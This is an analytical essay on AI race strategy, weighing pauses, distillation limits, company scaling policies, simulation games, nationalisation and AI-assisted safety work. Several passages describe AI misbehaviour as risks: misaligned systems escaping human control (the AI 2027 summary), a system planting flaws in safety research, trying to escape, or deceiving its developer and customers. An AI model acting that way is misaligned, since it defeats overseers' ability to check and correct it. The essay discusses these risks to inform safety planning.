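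The understanding goes further than one from 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it doesn't limit how either country trains AI or uses it for research, so both governments could accept it without slowing down. Neither has a clear way to check whether a human made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition, and that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

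The alert channel could help more with reaching a future restraint agreement, since shared evidence of danger makes a deal easier to reach. But a government that reports an incident also reveals something about what its AI can do, so it may prefer not to report it. Beijing is also less likely to believe American warnings while Washington is tightening chip controls.

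## What a leader can do when its lead runs out before its AI is shown to be safe

A leader that fails to get an agreement can still use its lead for safety work. Suppose a leading company or state is six months ahead and needs nine months to find out whether its newest system is aligned. If it stops all other development and the follower continues at the same pace, the follower will have a comparable system after six months, three months before the leader knows whether its own is aligned.

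But a follower that has been learning from the leader's releases may slow down when they stop:

| Follower's speed during the pause | Months it needs to catch up | Compared with the nine months needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 3 short |
| 80% | 7.5 | 1.5 short |
| 67% | 9 | Just enough |
| 50% | 12 | 3 to spare |

The leader has enough time if the follower slows to two-thirds of its original speed or less. The nine months allowed for showing that the AI is aligned are also a guess, since nobody has yet done this for a very capable system. If the work took 14 months, even a follower at half speed would catch up before it was done.

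The leader could slow to half speed instead of stopping. A follower six months behind and moving at full speed would then need 12 months to catch up. But by then the leader would have a system six months more advanced than the one it was worried about, and it might have to repeat much of the safety work.

### How much China learns from American models

In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American developers. The newsletter calls this learning "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind others. Drafting includes distillation, stealing secrets, copying proven techniques, and buying training data a few months late at a much lower price.

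The estimate rests partly on the Institute for Progress's work on computing power. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The institute used evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments to estimate that distillation closes about half of that lead. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole closes slightly more.

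If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned but would have to close the remaining gap largely by themselves. That would probably take them between 6.5 and 13.5 months. If the safety work took nine months, it would finish anywhere from 2.5 months after they caught up to 4.5 months before.

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. One is to restrict what developers use to build their models, such as computing power or AI that automates research. The United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by a little over three months, so American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about half of a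 seven-month lead.

The leader can also keep building models but test each one for longer before release. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. The delay wouldn't slow the growth of the leader's own capabilities, though.

The newsletter concludes that the United States could slow down without necessarily needing an agreement with China, but this is less certain than it sounds. A pause slows a follower much less if the leader has already released the system that worries it, because the follower can keep learning from any public model. American defences against distillation may also have removed some of the benefit of a pause. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts,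 the American lead should grow, but a pause would deprive Chinese developers of less than the estimate assumes. If the defences fail, resellers of American accounts will keep supplying Chinese developers.

The headline figures, however, seem to leave out the two months that the newsletter adds for models American companies keep in-house. If those months are included, a leading state might have about nine months even if its follower did not slow down.

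Events in late 2026 support the idea that Chinese developers slow down when they lose American help. Zhipu missed its November date for releasing its large model GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects its major releases to come 12 or more months apart, instead of six, if it loses all its overseas computing. These accounts come from unnamed people, and a delayed release doesn't mean progress has stopped. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, built on a much smaller existing model, and claims it performs like models about three or four times its size.

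In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects defences against distillation to affect updates to existing models soon, and limits on overseas computing to affect the large training runs behind new flagships. A leading state that paused could therefore gain more time by keeping its chip controls, although it would be withholding chips it might want to offer in a deal.

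All this helps a leading state more than a leading company. A company three months ahead of an American competitor has only those three months, because that competitor has good chips and depends much less on copying.

### Pausing anyway

A leader may decide to pause even though it expects the follower to catch up before the safety work is done. Suppose the leader's system would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed after six months, and a 10% chance if deployed after nine. The follower is less careful, and its system would have a 40% chance. Assume that whichever system is deployed first, if it works, keeps the other from doing harm.

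Deploying after six months then carries a 30% risk. Waiting carries a 40% risk if the follower deploys at that point and a 10% risk if it doesn't, so waiting is safer for the world unless the follower is more than two-thirds likely to deploy. If the follower's system were no more dangerous than the leader's, waiting would never be worse for the world, although the leader could lose the prize. If one side's working system did not protect anyone from the other side's, deploying early would add the leader's risk to the follower's, and waiting would be safer whatever the follower did.

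The case for rushing depends on the leader's beliefs that its rival is more reckless than it is and that its own system will keep the rival's in check. A leader will find both easy to believe, so it needs evidence for them.

Some plans allow for the leader to let a rival pass it. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes three outcomes at which planning by an imaginary developer called Magma could end. AI could take over its researchers' work, the frontier developers could pause together for more than about four months, or Magma could be "willingly overtaken". Letting a rival go first makes sense only if the rival's system is likely to be safer. A leader that has just found a flaw in its own system should at least ask whether the rival used the same methods.

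A leader with a short lead must also choose when to use it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues that if the leader stopped as soon as it was no longer sure of controlling smarter systems, it would have too little time left for a later and more important stage, when AI becomes capable enough to take over from human researchers and they need to make sure the handover is safe. The roadmap would accept some risk of losing control earlier to save time for that stage. A project with a large lead could pause at both points. Saving time for the later stage is reasonable if the later systems are much more useful for safety research, but that time is worthless if the developer loses control before then.

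### What companies have promised to do alone

Anthropic's rules take account of how much a developer can lose by pausing alone. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The leading American developers are so close together that Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. It can still slow down voluntarily, as it did in the autumn of 2026.

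The condition removes the promise when the leader is short of time. Anthropic could reply that a company with a small lead would achieve little by stopping, and that a promise it would probably break is no better than none. But a rival cannot easily tell whether the promise applies, because estimates of the lead vary so much.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

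That last test suits some dangers better than others. If a rival's model already helps amateurs make a virus, a second model with the same ability adds fairly little danger. Misalignment is different because each system could go wrong by itself, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to relax. If two systems each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing the second raises the total risk from 10% to 19%.

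A third developer could also weaken the safeguards at both companies, even if neither had become convinced that its own system was safe. A careless release by that developer could lead OpenAI to loosen its requirements, and a close race would leave Anthropic free to continue.

### Publishing the evidence

A leader that finds signs of danger could publish them, hoping to persuade rivals or governments to stop too. If outsiders need two months to check the evidence, a six-month lead will have shrunk to four months by the time they finish. The leader may also have to reveal what its system can do, and followers would then learn what is possible and perhaps how to achieve it.

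In September 2026 several researchers at the leading companies gave the public unusually direct warnings, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

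Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If China pulled ahead, he added, "then nothing else matters". The warnings gave him no reason to think China would behave differently. They were also mostly opinions, which an official can dismiss more easily than a test failure he has seen himself.

Developers could prepare for this by agreeing in advance what they will report, to whom and how quickly. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that OpenAI did not yet have a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, though it was working on one.

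### A last offer, and what happened in simulation games

The leader could also make rivals one more offer. It would have to concede more than it would have in an earlier offer, and the two sides would have only weeks to settle the terms and arrange inspections.

Simulation games give some idea of how people bargain under this pressure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most groups had eight to 12 players, divided into two teams playing governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two playing technology companies. In each turn, every team divides its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out all the results together.

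Teams in the game can keep their research and actions secret. They unlock more powerful AI as they advance, until at least one can build a system that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Several teams often reached this point in the same final turn, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, all three systems from three teams would be safe only about half the time.

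Players who had raced often began to negotiate near the end, but they usually could not find terms that satisfied both states. When they did rush an agreement, someone often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own research. Players also used deception. One company, for example, signed a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research was complete, then secretly went ahead anyway.

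The best endings came from teams that saw the danger early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strict verification. The facilitators also came to think that an agreement should guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments, and they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if there was such an agreement. A leading state could include this guarantee in a late offer without handing over any technology, but its rival would have to believe it.

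These findings are the impressions of three facilitators who had helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and then wrote the paper. They completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. The designers built in the assumption that companies will outrun governments that don't act in advance, so this result is unsurprising. Nearly all the games included AI experts, which makes the moves more realistic, but many players came from groups already worried about AI's risks.

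A game also has a known end, so a player who breaks a treaty in the last five minutes never has to deal with the other side again, whereas a real government would. We therefore can't use the games to estimate how often a late deal would fail. They are more useful for finding gaps in a plan, such as a treaty that doesn't cover secret research, and a government could use them to rehearse a late offer.

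### Coercion

In the games, the losing state often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. A leading state running out of time might consider force too. It could threaten a follower with sanctions, sabotage its data centres with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb them.

Coercion is an option only for governments, and it is more likely to delay a determined state than to stop it. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. An attack by the United States or China on the other's AI facilities could lead to a war between nuclear powers. Even a threat could persuade the follower to hide its programme and cut its safety work. These dangers make coercion a very poor substitute for an agreement.

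### Limits imposed by the state

A leading company can ask its government to slow down all the developers under its authority. Suppose the company is three months ahead of its nearest domestic competitor, and its country is seven months ahead of the rest of the world. If the government holds back all of those developers, the company has seven months for safety work instead of three. If the work needs nine months, the company is still two months short, unless its nearest foreign competitor slows to about 78% of its speed.

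Legislation is unlikely to pass in time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. A leader with six months would need a government that already had emergency powers and officials who understood the evidence and were willing to use those powers.

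Those officials would also have to be willing to use up the national lead. Qian thinks fear of China is partly psychological. Evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or about to win. A better estimate of the lead may therefore not persuade officials to use up any of it.

Companies have sometimes opposed modest rules, which makes it harder to convince officials later that they sincerely want an emergency halt. For example, Axios quoted New York Assemblymember Alex Bores criticising OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

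### Merging efforts

A government can also bring the leading companies together. This would pool their chips and safety researchers and end the race between them, without the bargaining over shares that a private merger requires. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes something similar. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

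*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) summarises the scenario's two endings. In one, the AI systems are misaligned and escape all human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises AI before it is too late, and the company's chief executive becomes one of several members of a committee that oversees it. The team does not present this ending as ideal, because it leaves so much power with the committee.

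Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. That is a good reason to take *AI 2027*'s forecasts of capabilities seriously, but only weak evidence about how a government would act in a crisis. The scenario's two endings illustrate possibilities and can't show that nationalisation would make AI safe, since a government could take over the companies and race even harder.

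A merger would also use up some of the time it was meant to save. If companies spent two months combining their staff and computer systems, a seven-month national lead would leave five for the combined safety work. The companies could shorten the delay by agreeing beforehand which researchers and data centres to move first.

### Using the system for safety research

The leader could keep the system in-house instead of releasing it, and use it to speed up the safety work. Keeping it in-house also denies followers a new model to copy. Suppose that using all of its AI systems' labour for the safety work would make that work go three times as fast, cutting it from nine months to three. If the leader used only a quarter of that labour, the work would go one and a half times as fast and take six months, which is as long as the lead. If it used less than a quarter, the work would not finish before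 the lead ran out.

Once AI can speed up research on its own successors, the systems that could do safety work will also be extremely valuable for capabilities work, and a company that fears being overtaken will be tempted to use them for that. Companies therefore need to decide in advance how much of this AI labour to reserve for safety. In October 2025 80,000 Hours recorded an interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra about this plan and noted that no company had committed to a particular fraction.

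The plan's more basic difficulty is that the leader would be relying on a system it doesn't yet trust. A misaligned system could deliberately put flaws in its safety research, or try to escape. People would have to check its work and limit its access to computers and networks, which would reduce the time it saved. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time however many researchers are available. The leader would do best to give the system tasks whose results people can check easily, such as finding faults in security software or designing tests that another model then fails.

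### Deploying before the evidence is in

A leader could release the system with restrictions, for example to a few vetted customers who use it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. The leader would earn some money and might make the world harder to attack before a follower released something similar. Restrictions can prevent much of the misuse and make copying harder. They protect less against misalignment, since a system that could deceive its developer could probably deceive a customer. The leader would also need to be able to shut the system off, and competitors might push the leader to admit more customers every month.

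Finally, it could deploy without such restrictions and accept the risk. People disagree about how much competition forces companies to do this. Wiblin reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, strongly rejects the idea that every developer wishes it could slow down but feels forced to race. Karnofsky thinks humanity is taking far more risk than it should, but he sees a roughly 50% chance that things will go well even if humanity remains reckless.

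If he is right about developers' motives, a promise that everyone else will wait may not stop them. His odds are also a very weak argument for deploying, because they leave about an even chance that things will go badly. A leader whose lead has run out can still postpone the decision for as long as the follower has not deployed. It may be unable to undo a release in the sixth month, and if it waits until the seventh, it will have another month of tests and know more about what the follower is doing.
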